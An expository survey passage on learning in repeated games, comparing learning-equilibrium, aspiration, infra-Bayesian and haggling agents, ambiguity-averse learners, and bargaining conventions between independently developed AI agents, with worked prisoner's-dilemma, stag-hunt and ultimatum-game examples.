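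Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither designer can gain by replacing its own, whichever game the players turn out to be in. The equilibrium is efficient, in the computer science sense, if players who follow the algorithms soon earn nearly what they would get in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and a player who departs from them soon gains nothing by it. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required precision.

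Brafman and Tennenholtz construct such a pair for two players who see each other's actions and payoffs but don't know the game in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 would cooperate twice and then defect twice while player 2 alternates, so after four rounds they have seen every cell of the payoff table. They then compute and play an equilibrium, using a shared method to choose one if there are several. If one player departs from the plan, the other switches to holding down the offender's payoff. The punisher may not have seen the whole table yet, so it assumes that every untried combination gives the offender nothing, plays the best punishment on that assumption, and corrects the table whenever it is wrong. With k actions each, there are only k² combinations to learn, so the offender's gains soon end.

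In the prisoner's dilemma, this procedure leads to mutual defection, because that is the stage game's only equilibrium. A second version, the Pareto efficient learning equilibrium, aims for the largest total payoff instead and lets the players pay each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the largest total comes from mutual cooperation, which needs no payments. In the pub game, the friends could always meet at X, with friend 1 paying 0.5 to friend 2 each time, so both get 2.5.

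The published proof sketch needs a small repair. It has the player who gains more from the efficient outcome pay the other player half of their joint gain over their maximin payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma paid only 1.2 each. The largest total would then be 3, reached when one player defects alone and gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The joint gain would be 1, so the cooperator would receive ½, less than the 1 it could guarantee itself. Paying half the difference between the two players' gains works. Here that payment is 1.5, which leaves each player with 1.5.

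Both versions depend on the players seeing each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games in which player 1's payoffs are the same and player 2's differ:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Game 1: up** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 |
| **Game 1: down** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 |
| **Game 2: up** | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Game 2: down** | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The only equilibrium is down and right in game 1, and up and left in game 2. If player 1 can't see player 2's payoffs, it can't tell the games apart, so player 2 can play game 2 as if it were game 1. This leads player 1 to go down and raises player 2's payoff from 9 to 10. So no pair of algorithms is an efficient learning equilibrium for both games. Hagglers also see actions but not each other's payoffs, so no rule limited to their information can meet this standard in every game.

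If the players always receive identical payoffs, each needs to see only its own payoff. Brafman and Tennenholtz have both players act at random for a fixed period, after which each repeats the action that gave it its best payoff. The same procedure works in the stag hunt, because players receive a payoff of 2 only when both hunt stag. The probability that this happens at least once in twenty random rounds is 99.7%. Hagglers would probably need thousands of rounds because they have no agreed period of exploration.

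### Choosing among several equilibria

Wang and Sandholm, in *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time*, study games in which each action of one player has a matching action of the other, and each matching pair is an equilibrium where a player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. The stag hunt and the pub game are of this kind, but the prisoner's dilemma is not. The players start without knowing the game, and their payoffs are noisy. They first act at random until they can identify the equilibria with confidence, then replace all payoffs with 0 except those of the efficient equilibria. After that, each player draws a sample from its memory of recent rounds, best-responds to it for several rounds, and stays with an equilibrium permanently once play has settled on it.

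In the altered stag hunt, the safe choice of hunting rabbit pays 0, so any sign that the partner might hunt stag makes stag the better choice. If there is no such sign, the players break the tie in favour of the better equilibrium. In the pub game, both equilibria are efficient and the sampling decides between them. Wang and Sandholm prove that both players come within a chosen margin of an efficient equilibrium with high probability in polynomial time. They also describe a version for players who see each other's actions but not payoffs. These players use their actions to signal where they think the equilibria are, and occasional random moves then steer them towards an efficient one.

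Under two later rules, a player needs to see only its own payoffs. In 2012, Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young designed one that leads players to spend most of their time at the stage game's pure equilibrium with the largest total payoff, if one exists. In the prisoner's dilemma this again means mutual defection. In 2014, Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao dropped the requirement that the outcome be an equilibrium. Under their rule, content players repeat their action except for rare experiments, and discontent players act at random. After a change, a player whose payoff is u, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), where ε is small.

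Two players therefore become content together with probability ε^(2 − u₁ − u₂), which depends only on the sum of their payoffs. If we divide the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by 4 and set ε = 0.01, this probability is about 0.01 for mutual cooperation, 0.003 when only one player defects, and 0.001 for mutual defection. As ε shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the largest total payoff. But a player who abandoned the rule and always defected would do better, so the rule suits a designer who controls every player, such as the operator of a wind farm.

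*Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games* (Jindani, 2024) combines efficiency with equilibrium by letting players learn strategies for the repeated game. Its two players test their models of each other's strategies, as Foster and Young's hypothesis testers do. A player may also drop a model that passes the test, with probability ε^f(v), where v is the player's recent average payoff and f is an increasing function. Players therefore experiment more when their recent payoffs are low, much as aspiration learners do.

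Jindani's main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 0. A lone defector gets 5 if it is player 1 and 3 if it is player 2, while the cooperator gets −1. Suppose f measures a player's payoff as a share of the most it could get while the other gets at least its minimax payoff of 0. The most player 1 could get is 4, and the most player 2 could get is 8/3. At (2, 2) the shares are ½ and ¾, so player 1 experiments with probability ε^0.5. At (2.4, 1.6) both shares are 0.6, so each player experiments with probability ε^0.6. This is much smaller than ε^0.5 when ε is very small, and the players spend nearly all their time near (2.4, 1.6), the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution. If f is simply the payoff, they end up near (2, 2).

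According to the theorem, the players are close to an efficient equilibrium almost all of the time, and the equilibrium's threats are credible. The surviving strategies are forgiving. Grim-trigger players who make occasional mistakes earn close to 0 on average and keep experimenting, because one mistake ends cooperation and restoring it takes two simultaneous mistakes.

The theorem applies only at extreme parameter values, with a small ε and tests long enough for that ε. For the experiments at (2, 2) to be ten times as frequent as those at (2.4, 1.6), ε must be 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem also requires an efficient outcome at which f gives both players the same number. If f equals the payoff, a game whose only efficient outcome pays 2 to one player and 1 to the other has no such outcome, and Jindani can show only that each player gets at least 1.

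### When the others use a different rule

Most of these guarantees assume that everyone has adopted the same rule.

| Rule | What a player observes | Guarantee | What the players must have in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aspiration learning | Its own payoffs | Probably efficient, if aspirations move slowly | The rule, and suitable initial aspirations |
| Brafman and Tennenholtz | Everyone's actions and payoffs | Stage-game equilibrium payoffs, or the largest total with side payments | The order of exploration and the method of choosing an outcome |
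| Wang and Sandholm | Everyone's actions and either all payoffs or its own | Nearly efficient equilibrium in coordination games | The exploration phase and the sampling rule |
| Pradelski and Young | Its own payoffs | Usually the pure equilibrium with the largest total | The rule |
| Marden, Young and Pao | Its own payoffs | Usually the largest total | The rule |
| Jindani | Everyone's actions and its own payoffs | Usually an efficient equilibrium of the repeated game | The kind of rule, and functions f that agree at an efficient outcome |

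Brafman and Tennenholtz make this objection to earlier work. Economists could assume a common learning rule because they were describing people, who are all built alike, but separate designers have no reason to choose the same one. Learning equilibrium explains why a designer would keep its algorithm if the other designer has chosen the matching one, but not how they come to match. Suppose two designers choose algorithms of this type for the prisoner's dilemma, but one explores the actions in a different order. Each algorithm would treat the other as having deviated and punish it, so both would defect forever.

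In *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz require learning rules to remain an equilibrium after any finite period in which players depart from them. One of their examples shows how an equilibrium can fail this requirement. Two players alternate in step between the same two actions, so that both get 1 in one round and 5 in the next, an average of 3. If anything unexpected happens, both switch to a worthless action forever. A single slip in the first round then leaves both with 0, and resuming the rules is no longer an equilibrium, because in one of the two possible games a player could get 1 by doing something else. Ashlagi and colleagues construct robust rules for repeated auctions in which bidders see only the winning bid and how many people made it. These rules also survive temporary errors in this information, but the players must still have compatible rules to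 return to.

Some results hold against opponents that use different learning rules, but their guarantees are weaker. Aspiration learners in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting against an opponent who always defects, because their payoffs never exceed 1 and only defecting consistently yields 1. SALT's guarantee holds against any opponent. Neither result establishes whether the learner would reach an efficient outcome with a cooperative stranger.

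Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, propose a standard that covers such strangers. They argue that no learner can do well against every possible opponent, so the designer should choose a target class of opponents and require the learner to get at least the value of a best response against that class. The learner should also protect itself against opponents outside the class and coordinate with copies of itself. They give algorithms for opponents with fixed mixed actions and for adaptive opponents with limited memory. Against adaptive opponents, a learner may have to teach as well as learn. In one of their games, the opponent's reply to a player's dominant action gives the player a payoff of 2, but sticking to the apparently worse action can lead the opponent to a reply that gives the player 3. A haggler's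 set of hypotheses has a similar role to the target class, since it determines which opponents the haggler can do well against.

People are the most important opponents outside any designer's control. In *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), Crandall and colleagues paired people with an algorithm that builds a set of strategies from the description of a game and uses an aspiration level to choose among them. Without communication, people did not reliably cooperate with the algorithm or with each other. When the players could send short messages, people cooperated with the algorithm about as often as with other people. The people and the algorithm did not share a learning rule, but they could propose a plan in words that both understood.

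## Does caution keep learners in poor outcomes?

Worst-case reasoning protects a player from opponents it cannot predict, but it can also stop the player from testing whether those opponents would cooperate. This is the first point on which the approaches to learning described so far disagree. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, prove a theorem that seems to count against caution. Infra-Bayesians reply that their agents are cautious in a different place.

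### Why familiar actions look better

The theorem is about large populations whose members meet at random to play the same game over and over. As in any self-confirming equilibrium, a player's beliefs must fit what it observes but may be wrong about what it never tries. The player considers several models of how the others play, gives each model m a probability μ(m), and values a strategy s at

V(s) = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(m) · φ(U(s, m)) ), summed over the models m.

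Here U(s, m) is the expected payoff of s if m is true. If φ is a straight line, V(s) is the ordinary Bayesian average. As φ becomes more concave, models with low U(s, m) count more, and in the limit only the worst one counts. If players always see their own payoffs, every self-confirming equilibrium remains self-confirming when they become more averse to ambiguity, and new equilibria may appear.

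The proof compares familiar strategies with untried ones. A player who has followed one strategy for a long time knows its average payoff. All the models that still fit the player's data predict that average, so the strategy's value doesn't depend on φ. The models can predict different payoffs for an untried strategy, and a more concave φ lowers that strategy's value. So if staying with the familiar strategy was optimal before, it is still optimal with a more concave φ.

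In one of the paper's examples, each of two players either stops or continues. A player who stops gets 1, and one who continues while the other stops gets 2. If both continue, they play matching pennies, where the winner gets 4 and the loser 0. In the Nash equilibrium nobody stops and everyone averages 2. But a player who always stops never learns how the others play heads and tails, and might think they are equally likely to all show heads or all show tails. With φ(U) = U^(1/α), showing heads is then worth 4/2^α, which is 2 at α = 1, 1 at α = 2 and 0.5 at α = 3. Players can therefore go on stopping forever, and get half of what they could have had, if α is at least 2, but no belief supports stopping if α is lower.

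The new equilibria need not be worse than the old ones, because the bias favours whatever players are used to. Two players who have settled on cooperation are also less tempted to test whether the other would let a defection pass. In an earlier example, such a test permanently ended cooperation with a player using grim trigger.

The result also has limits that matter for repeated games:

- If a player learns the same things whatever it does, all these equilibria are Nash equilibria, however cautious the players are. In the simultaneous stag hunt each player sees the other's move either way, so caution adds no new equilibrium. Hunting rabbits was one already.
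- If players can commit to a coin toss, ambiguity aversion no longer changes the set of equilibria. In the example, tossing a coin between heads and tails averages 2 against any opponents, so nobody stops.
- The players ignore the effect of their actions on others' later behaviour. Battigalli and colleagues (2015) expect similar effects in repeated games, but the theorem does not cover them.

In a long game between two partners, a player can't see how the other would respond to a change of course. In a stag hunt, for example, a player who hunts rabbits sees every move its partner makes but doesn't know what would happen if it hunted stag five times in a row.

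### Patience against caution

The 2015 players look only at the current round, so they never accept a loss now to learn something useful for later. *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2017) studies a single learner who does care about the future. In its main example, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are yellow or green. In each round the learner bets on black or yellow and gets 1 if it is right, but sees only whether it won. It considers it equally likely that yellow makes up two thirds, one third or none of the balls.

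Betting on black wins a third of the time and reveals nothing about yellow. A player can instead test yellow by betting on it once, then staying with it after a win or returning to black after a loss. For a Bayesian, the first bet on yellow is worth the same as a bet on black, 0.33, and each later round is worth 0.41. The paper measures ambiguity aversion by λ, with φ(U) = −e^(−λU). At λ = 1, the first bet on yellow is worth 0.30 and each later round 0.40, so the test is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above about 0.35. At λ = 10, the values are 0.11 and 0.37, and γ must be above about 0.87. A player with a lower γ bets on black forever, even if yellow would win twice as often. The paper calls such familiar actions "certainty traps".

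Caution can even stop a player from acting on information it gets without giving up any payoff. In another of the paper's examples, the player can bet on black and also see the colour of the ball. The urn is equally likely to be one with 5/12 yellow and 3/12 green or one with these shares swapped. At λ = 10, the best plan for two rounds is to bet on black first, then on yellow if a yellow ball appeared. Before play starts, the player values the second round of this plan at 0.336, slightly more than the 0.333 from betting on black. But once a yellow ball has appeared, the player values a bet on yellow at only 0.321 and stays with black. The infra-Bayesian update rule is designed to avoid such reversals.

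If the state of the world is drawn independently each round and the player has finitely many models, its beliefs converge with probability 1 and its actions eventually form a self-confirming equilibrium of the 2015 kind. At least one model must fit everything the player goes on to observe. So these learners are unsure which of their models is right, but they don't face a world that none of them fits. *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (2025) finds that players who come to consider more extreme possibilities, all consistent with their evidence, are more likely to stay with past behaviour and end up objectively worse off.

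### The infra-Bayesian reply

In these models each hypothesis is a precise distribution, and the player is cautious across hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent is cautious only within each hypothesis and weights the hypotheses by its prior, so a hypothesis that predicts good outcomes can affect its choice even if the worst hypothesis predicts very bad ones.

Suppose that a stag hunter gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis "after I hunt stag for 5 rounds, the other joins me for as long as I continue" and 0.9 to "anything may happen". To test the first hypothesis, it must hunt stag alone for five rounds and then once more to see whether the partner has joined. If the hypothesis is true, the test yields 0 for five rounds and 2 afterwards, which is worth 2γ⁵. Under "anything may happen", the worst case is six rounds of 0, after which the hunter returns to rabbits, so the test is worth γ⁶. The weighted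 sum is

0.1 × 2γ⁵ + 0.9 × γ⁶ = 0.2γ⁵ + 0.9γ⁶,

and hunting rabbits is worth 1 under both hypotheses. At γ = 0.99 the test is worth about 1.04, so the agent tests. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about 0.82, so the agent hunts rabbits forever. The two options are equal at γ ≈ 0.984.

The result depends on how the player combines the two hypotheses. The smooth rule in the second row applies the formula for V(s) above, with φ(U) = −e^(−2U), to the guarantee under each hypothesis.

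| Rule across hypotheses | Value of the test at γ = 0.95 | Value of the test at γ = 0.99 | Tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 0.74 | 0.94 | Never |
| Smooth rule with λ = 2 | 0.78 | 0.99 | Only if more patient still |
| Prior-weighted average (infra-Bayesian) | 0.82 | 1.04 | If γ is above about 0.984 |
| Best case (haggling) | 1.55 | 1.90 | If γ is above about 0.87 |

Only the player who takes the worst case across hypotheses refuses at every γ below 1. For the others, the loss from six bad rounds shrinks as γ rises, while the possible gain does not. The infra-Bayesian reply succeeds in the sense that caution within hypotheses does not stop a sufficiently patient agent from testing a hypothesis it gives some weight to.

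An agent must be more patient to test the hopeful hypothesis if it gives that hypothesis less weight. Its discount factor γ must be above about 0.998 if the weight is 0.01, and above about 0.9998 if the weight is 0.001, which means caring about roughly the next 6,000 rounds. An agent that does not test the hypothesis also sees nothing that would change the weight.

Caution stops a player from running a test only if the test puts a guaranteed payoff at risk. In the cake-splitting game, the other two players can hold a player to 0 whatever it does, so the hypothesis "anything may happen" gives every plan the same value and does not affect which plan the agent chooses. A weight of one in a million on the hypothesis "if I name player 2, it names me back" is then enough to determine what the agent does, at any γ.

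The reply also depends on which doubts the agent places within a single hypothesis and which it spreads across several. The earlier hunter whose single hypothesis puts the partner's chance of hunting stag between 0.4 and 0.6 hunts rabbits forever, even if the true chance is 0.6. If it instead had one hypothesis for 0.4 and another for 0.6, it could learn which was right by watching the partner, and it would end up hunting stag for 1.2 per round. The theory doesn't require the agent to use two hypotheses instead of one.

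### Is optimism across hypotheses rational?

A haggling agent tests the hopeful hypothesis whenever 2γ⁵ exceeds 1 (γ above about 0.87), whatever the hypothesis's prior weight. At γ = 0.95 and a prior weight of 0.1, it follows a plan worth 0.82 under its own prior when it could have had 1. Anyone who thinks the prior expresses the agent's beliefs will regard this as a mistake.

The mistake can greatly reduce the haggler's payoff. Suppose that it has a hypothesis of this kind for every number of rounds k: after it hunts stag k times in a row, the partner joins. The hypothesis for k is worth 2γᵏ, and the haggler tries the hypotheses in order until the next one is worth less than 1. If the partner only ever hunts rabbits, the haggler hunts stag alone for 14 rounds at γ = 0.95 and for 69 rounds at γ = 0.99. Its payoff is about 0.5 in both cases, because the rounds it spends searching carry about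 half of the total discounted weight. More patience doesn't help, because it also makes longer searches seem worthwhile. Proposition 1 of the haggling proposal still holds, because it keeps the set of hypotheses fixed while γ approaches 1.

A prior-weighted agent with the same hypotheses can't lose this much. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to "anything may happen" and divides the other 0.1 among the remaining hypotheses. Hunting rabbits has a weighted score of at least 1, so the agent's plan must too. The remaining hypotheses contribute at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so "anything may happen" must contribute at least 0.8. The agent therefore gets at least 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, against any partner and at any γ.

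One defence of optimism is that the prior weights are not evidence. A hunter who has never met its partner has no data to support the figure 0.1, and it may not want an arbitrary number to rule out cooperation for good. The compromise rule of Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, which minimises the largest possible loss, needs no prior. At γ = 0.95, the largest loss is 0.26 from testing (if the partner never joins) and 0.55 from refusing to test (if the partner would have joined). Testing is therefore the better of the two plans under this rule, as it is whenever γ is above about 0.93. This supports testing without a strong prior, but not the haggler's readiness to test however much of its safe payoff it might lose.

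A second defence is that the haggler's loss at a given γ has a bound that doesn't depend on the prior. Optimism isn't needed for the guarantee in the limit, because Proposition 1 implies that any finite set of resettable hypotheses is learnable, so a prior-weighted agent gets the same guarantee. But at a given γ, the prior-weighted agent's loss under a hypothesis can be large if the weight on that hypothesis is small. At γ = 0.999 and weight 0.001, for example, it hunts rabbits and gets 1, when it could have got almost 2 with the same partner. A designer who wants a bound that holds for every hypothesis, whatever its weight, therefore has a reason to build an agent that tests them all.

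Optimism also does better when others are optimistic. Suppose two players with γ = 0.95 hold the two hypotheses of the worked example, with weights 0.1 and 0.9. Two hagglers both hunt stag from the first round on and get 2 each. Two prior-weighted agents hunt rabbits and get 1 each. If a haggler meets a prior-weighted agent, the haggler gets 0.74 and the other gets 1. The choice between the two rules is therefore also a stag hunt, though a less risky one than the original. Optimism is better if the other player is optimistic with a probability above about 21%, compared with 50% for hunting stag in a single round.

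This is an argument for optimism among optimists. It does not show that a player who knows nothing about the others should be one.

### What would settle the question

A theorem about prior-weighted learners would be the most informative. Suppose two of them play the stag hunt, and each gives a fixed share of its prior to password hypotheses. If the probability that they end up hunting stag together goes to 1 as they become more patient and their hypothesis sets grow, then optimism is only a convenient way to organise the search. If they can keep hunting rabbits however patient they are, while hagglers with the same hypotheses end up hunting stag, then the cooperation comes from the optimism. Nobody appears to have proved either result.

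The order of the two limits would matter. If a total weight of 0.1 is spread evenly over a million passwords, each has a weight of one in ten million, and an agent must be extremely patient to find any one password worth testing on its own. A theorem that let patience grow first would have few implications for agents whose patience is fixed.

A more ambitious theorem would derive cooperation from a guarantee on each learner's loss, whatever algorithm the learner uses. The guarantee would be that the loss under every true hypothesis is at most a constant times 1 − γ, where the constant does not depend on the prior. This guarantee alone does not imply cooperation. The earlier learner that hunts rabbits for a thousand rounds before it starts haggling satisfies it, because the delay only makes the constant larger, but a partner with only 31 passwords will have used them up long before the haggling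 starts. The theorem therefore also needs a condition on the timing of the learners' tests relative to each other.

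## Do efficient agreements require a shared convention?

Players who use reflective oracles are guaranteed to learn about each other only if they all use the same oracle. *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* proposes a weaker requirement, under which agents may have different priors and hypotheses but must all be hagglers. Even then, a developer who knows that the other side's agent will lower its demands can choose how quickly its own agent lowers its own. Researchers disagree about whether agents of different origins can reach efficient outcomes without already sharing a convention.

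### Two things to agree on

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers developers who each release a learning agent to act for them. Ideally, the agents would maximize a measure of welfare that all the developers accept, and no developer could gain by releasing a different agent. Clifton sees two obstacles to this, even if the developers agree on the measure.

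The equilibrium selection problem is that many combinations of agents can meet this standard. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* observes that strategies from different equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma typically fail to cooperate with each other. Clifton imagines two teams that each train a population of agents until its members treat each other fairly. In the pub game, friends in one population might always meet at X and those in the other always at Y. If friend 1 comes from the first population and friend 2 from the second, they go to different pubs and get 1 each, even though each plays a strategy from an efficient equilibrium.

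The prior selection problem arises when agents have private information. In Clifton's example, a Threatener demands resources from a Target, who doesn't know whether the Threatener has committed to carrying out its threat. If the Target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out, it gives in when it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20%. A Threatener who can commit does so only if it expects the Target to give in. If the Target puts the chance at 10% but the Threatener believes the Target puts it at 30%, the Target refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. This can't happen if they share one estimate, because the Target gives in when it is above 20% and the Threatener doesn't commit when it is below.

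Developers could avoid both problems by building a single agent or choosing their agents together. If that isn't feasible, Clifton suggests that they agree on procedures for the most dangerous encounters, including a formula for calculating a common probability from jointly observed data. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs wouldn't work, because the Target gains by understating its belief.

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, replied that developers who can coordinate this closely might as well release one agent, and that the real difficulty is that you don't know who your partner is. Clifton answered that the developers may have different goals and enforce their agreement by punishment, and that optimal play always depends on what the others do. Another commenter thought that developers might settle a few points in advance, but that their agents will meet far more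 situations than those points cover. The newsletter's objection is convincing for developers who can settle everything, but other developers need agents that can work out the rest for themselves.

### Choosing how fast to concede

A haggler's prior determines how long it keeps making high demands, so a developer who chooses the prior also chooses how fast the haggler concedes. The payoffs below are illustrative and assume that hagglers settle efficiently once their demands are compatible, which nobody has proved.

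Suppose two developers build hagglers for the prisoner's dilemma, and each gives its agent either a short list of ambitious hypotheses (fast) or a long one (slow). Two fast agents soon cooperate and get 2 each. When a slow agent plays a fast one, they settle on 2.25 for the slow agent and 1.5 for the fast one. Two slow agents also end up cooperating, but only after a long period of mutual defection at 1 each per round. If this period carries a share d of the total discounted weight, each gets d + 2(1 − d) = 2 − d.

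| | Other is fast | Other is slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fast** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 2.25 |
| **Slow** | 2.25, 1.5 | 2 − d, 2 − d |

If d is above ½, this is a game of Chicken, in which each player wants to hold out if the other gives way, but a clash is the worst outcome for both. A delay of 1,000 rounds at γ = 0.999 gives d ≈ 0.63, so two slow agents get only 1.37 each. The game has two equilibria without randomness, and each developer prefers the one in which its own agent is slow. If the developers can't coordinate, they may end up in the mixed equilibrium, where each chooses slow with probability 0.65, their agents clash about 43% of the time, and each averages 1.67.

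If d is below ½, a developer does better with a slow agent, whatever the other developer does. At γ = 0.9999, the same 1,000 rounds carry less than 10% of the weight, and two slow agents get about 1.90 each. Sufficient patience therefore leads both developers to choose slow agents, but this prisoner's dilemma is mild because the loss when both agents are slow goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

The delay stays harmless only if it doesn't grow with patience. If a more patient agent gets a longer list, so that the delay is 10,000 rounds at γ = 0.9999, the delay again accounts for 63% of the discounted weight. But such an agent loses the guarantee of Proposition 2. Against tit-for-tat, for example, it might defect through all these rounds before trying cooperation, and get about 1.37 when it could have guaranteed itself nearly 2 under a true hypothesis in its set. A developer whose agent will also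 meet partners who don't haggle therefore has a reason to limit its stubbornness.

Stubbornness may also backfire against a fast agent. If the speeds differ greatly, the faster agent may fall back on ⊤, which leaves both with 1. If this happens with probability r, the slow agent averages 2.25 − 1.25r. When r is above 20%, this average is below 2, so two fast agents are in equilibrium. A player might therefore want to cause this breakdown deliberately, just often enough to make the other's stubbornness unprofitable.

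### Players who disagree about what is fair

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a rule of this kind in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His agents know each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma for four rounds, with total payoffs of 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. If an agent accepts anything better than 8, its partner can defect once and get 14, leaving it with 9. But if it insists on 12 each, it can't cooperate with a partner who honestly thinks that 11 for the agent and 13 for itself is fair. Yudkowsky's agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other player also gets less than it would have under the fair one. It therefore refuses (11, 13), which would reward the partner for its different standard, but can accept (10, 11).

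*Ultimatum game* applies the idea to a single offer. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair and is offered $4. If it always accepted such offers, a proposer who could foresee this would never offer $5. If it always refused them, two players whose standards of fairness differed by one cent would get nothing. So it accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the point at which the proposer would average $5, the same as from a fair split. At 83%, the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32. The proposer gains nothing by offering less than $5, and the responder still gets something from a proposer who sincerely disagrees about what is fair.

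The table compares the highest acceptance rates at which low offers give the proposer no advantage with the acceptance rates that *Ultimatum game* reports from an experiment with people.

| Offer | Highest rate at which the offer doesn't pay | People's acceptance rate | Proposer's average against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
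| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People reject low offers much more often than the rule requires. One possible reason is that some responders are more lenient than others. If most accept $3 with 70% probability but more than one in 14 accept it with 90% probability, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3 than $5.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, players don't need to share a standard of fairness, and small differences between their standards cost little. If the proposer thinks it deserves $5.10, the responder accepts about 98% of the time, so on average they lose only 2% of the money. The rule requires that proposers can foresee the responder's policy. It also assumes an idea of a fair outcome that nobody has derived from a more basic principle of rational choice.

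Yudkowsky suggested this solution after Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can always be efficient and also give players no reason to misrepresent their preferences. In the comments on the original post, Armstrong proposed instead that each player get the share the other considers fair for it. In the four-round example the payoffs would be 11 and 12, better for both than 10 and 11. Another commenter objected that a player's payoff would then not depend on how much it allots to the other, so a spiteful player could punish the other at no loss to itself.

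Yudkowsky's rule could remove the advantage of slow concession. A player who regards mutual cooperation as fair could accept the cycle (payoffs 1.5 and 2.25) with probability just below 80% and otherwise defect forever. Its opponent would average just under 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 2. The player applying the rule would average only about 0.1 less than if it always accepted the cycle. But Gabor's hagglers can't follow the rule, because they need not know each other's payoffs and so can't tell whether a bargain is unfair.

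*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* extends the rule to any number of players. Each player has a fair set, the combinations of mixed actions under which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure picks a combination that is Pareto-efficient among those in every player's fair set. Such a combination exists if each player, whatever the others do, has a convex set of responses that it considers fair, and if these sets vary without sudden gaps as the others' actions change. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

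In the post's prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating player gives up 1 so that the other gets 2. If each player feels exploited only when the other gets more, the shared fair set contains the cases where both cooperate with equal probability. The best of these is full cooperation, which gives each player 1. Now suppose each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and that the other's payoff should fall by 0.1 for every unit by which its own falls short of 1.1. The best combination that both accept has each cooperating about 77% of the time, which gives each player about 0.77 instead of 1.

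The procedure can also leave more than one possible outcome. If player 2 considers an outcome fair whenever player 2 cooperates, and player 1 objects only to getting less than player 2, then player 2 always cooperates and player 1 may cooperate with any probability. All these outcomes are efficient, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily, so the players still need a convention to make sure that they pick the same one.

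### Improving on a disagreement without settling it

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer instead study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents play that are guaranteed to leave everyone at least as well off, whatever they would have done otherwise. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone must decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, which theory does not determine. But some games can be compared without knowing how they would be played. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that if two games have the same structure and no strictly dominated actions, the players will reach corresponding outcomes in both. If every outcome of one game is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding outcome of the other, and some are better, everyone should prefer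 the first game.

A surrogate goal is one way to build such an improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Suppose the Target's developer makes it treat the deletion of a worthless file exactly as it would treat the harm of 10. The Threatener can then threaten to delete the file and win concessions under the same conditions as before. If the two misjudge each other's beliefs and the Threatener carries out its threat, the Target's developer loses only a worthless file. The developers don't need a common prior, but the Threatener has to believe that the Target cares about the file.

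*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that can respond to each other's code. The programs first work out what their default versions would do. If the result is inefficient, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both, a step the paper calls renegotiation. In the pub game, two programs that would have gone to separate pubs could agree to meet. They would still have to choose which pub, so a smaller selection problem remains.

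An improvement may also change what developers choose in the first place. If two slow hagglers could skip their delay and get 1.9 each instead of 1.37, choosing a slow haggler would be better whatever the other developer did. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that these methods can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness, but that developers and AI systems may not adopt them. They might first commit to strategies that rule such improvements out, or weaken the other side's incentive to agree.

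### Learning a stranger's convention

A newcomer could also learn the convention that others already use. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, study a population whose members play a two-player game for a fixed number of rounds without knowing each other's payoffs. They assume that its members are:

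- Consistent: against any opponent, a member's average payoff is nearly as high as that of the best single action in hindsight.
- Compatible: when two members meet, they do about as well as in some equilibrium of the stage game that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

The paper proves that these assumptions alone do not ensure that a newcomer can cooperate with the members. Members may recognise each other by a handshake, a sequence of moves in the first k rounds that reveals each player's payoffs and determines which equilibrium they play. A member who sees a wrong move switches permanently to a safe learning rule. With two actions and a ten-round handshake, there are about a million possible openings. If all are equally common, a newcomer that has seen 100,000 of them still fails about 90% of the time. In the worst case, the partner then loses the whole payoff it could have had.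 Haggling would not help the newcomer, because a haggler tries many passwords and this population allows only one attempt.

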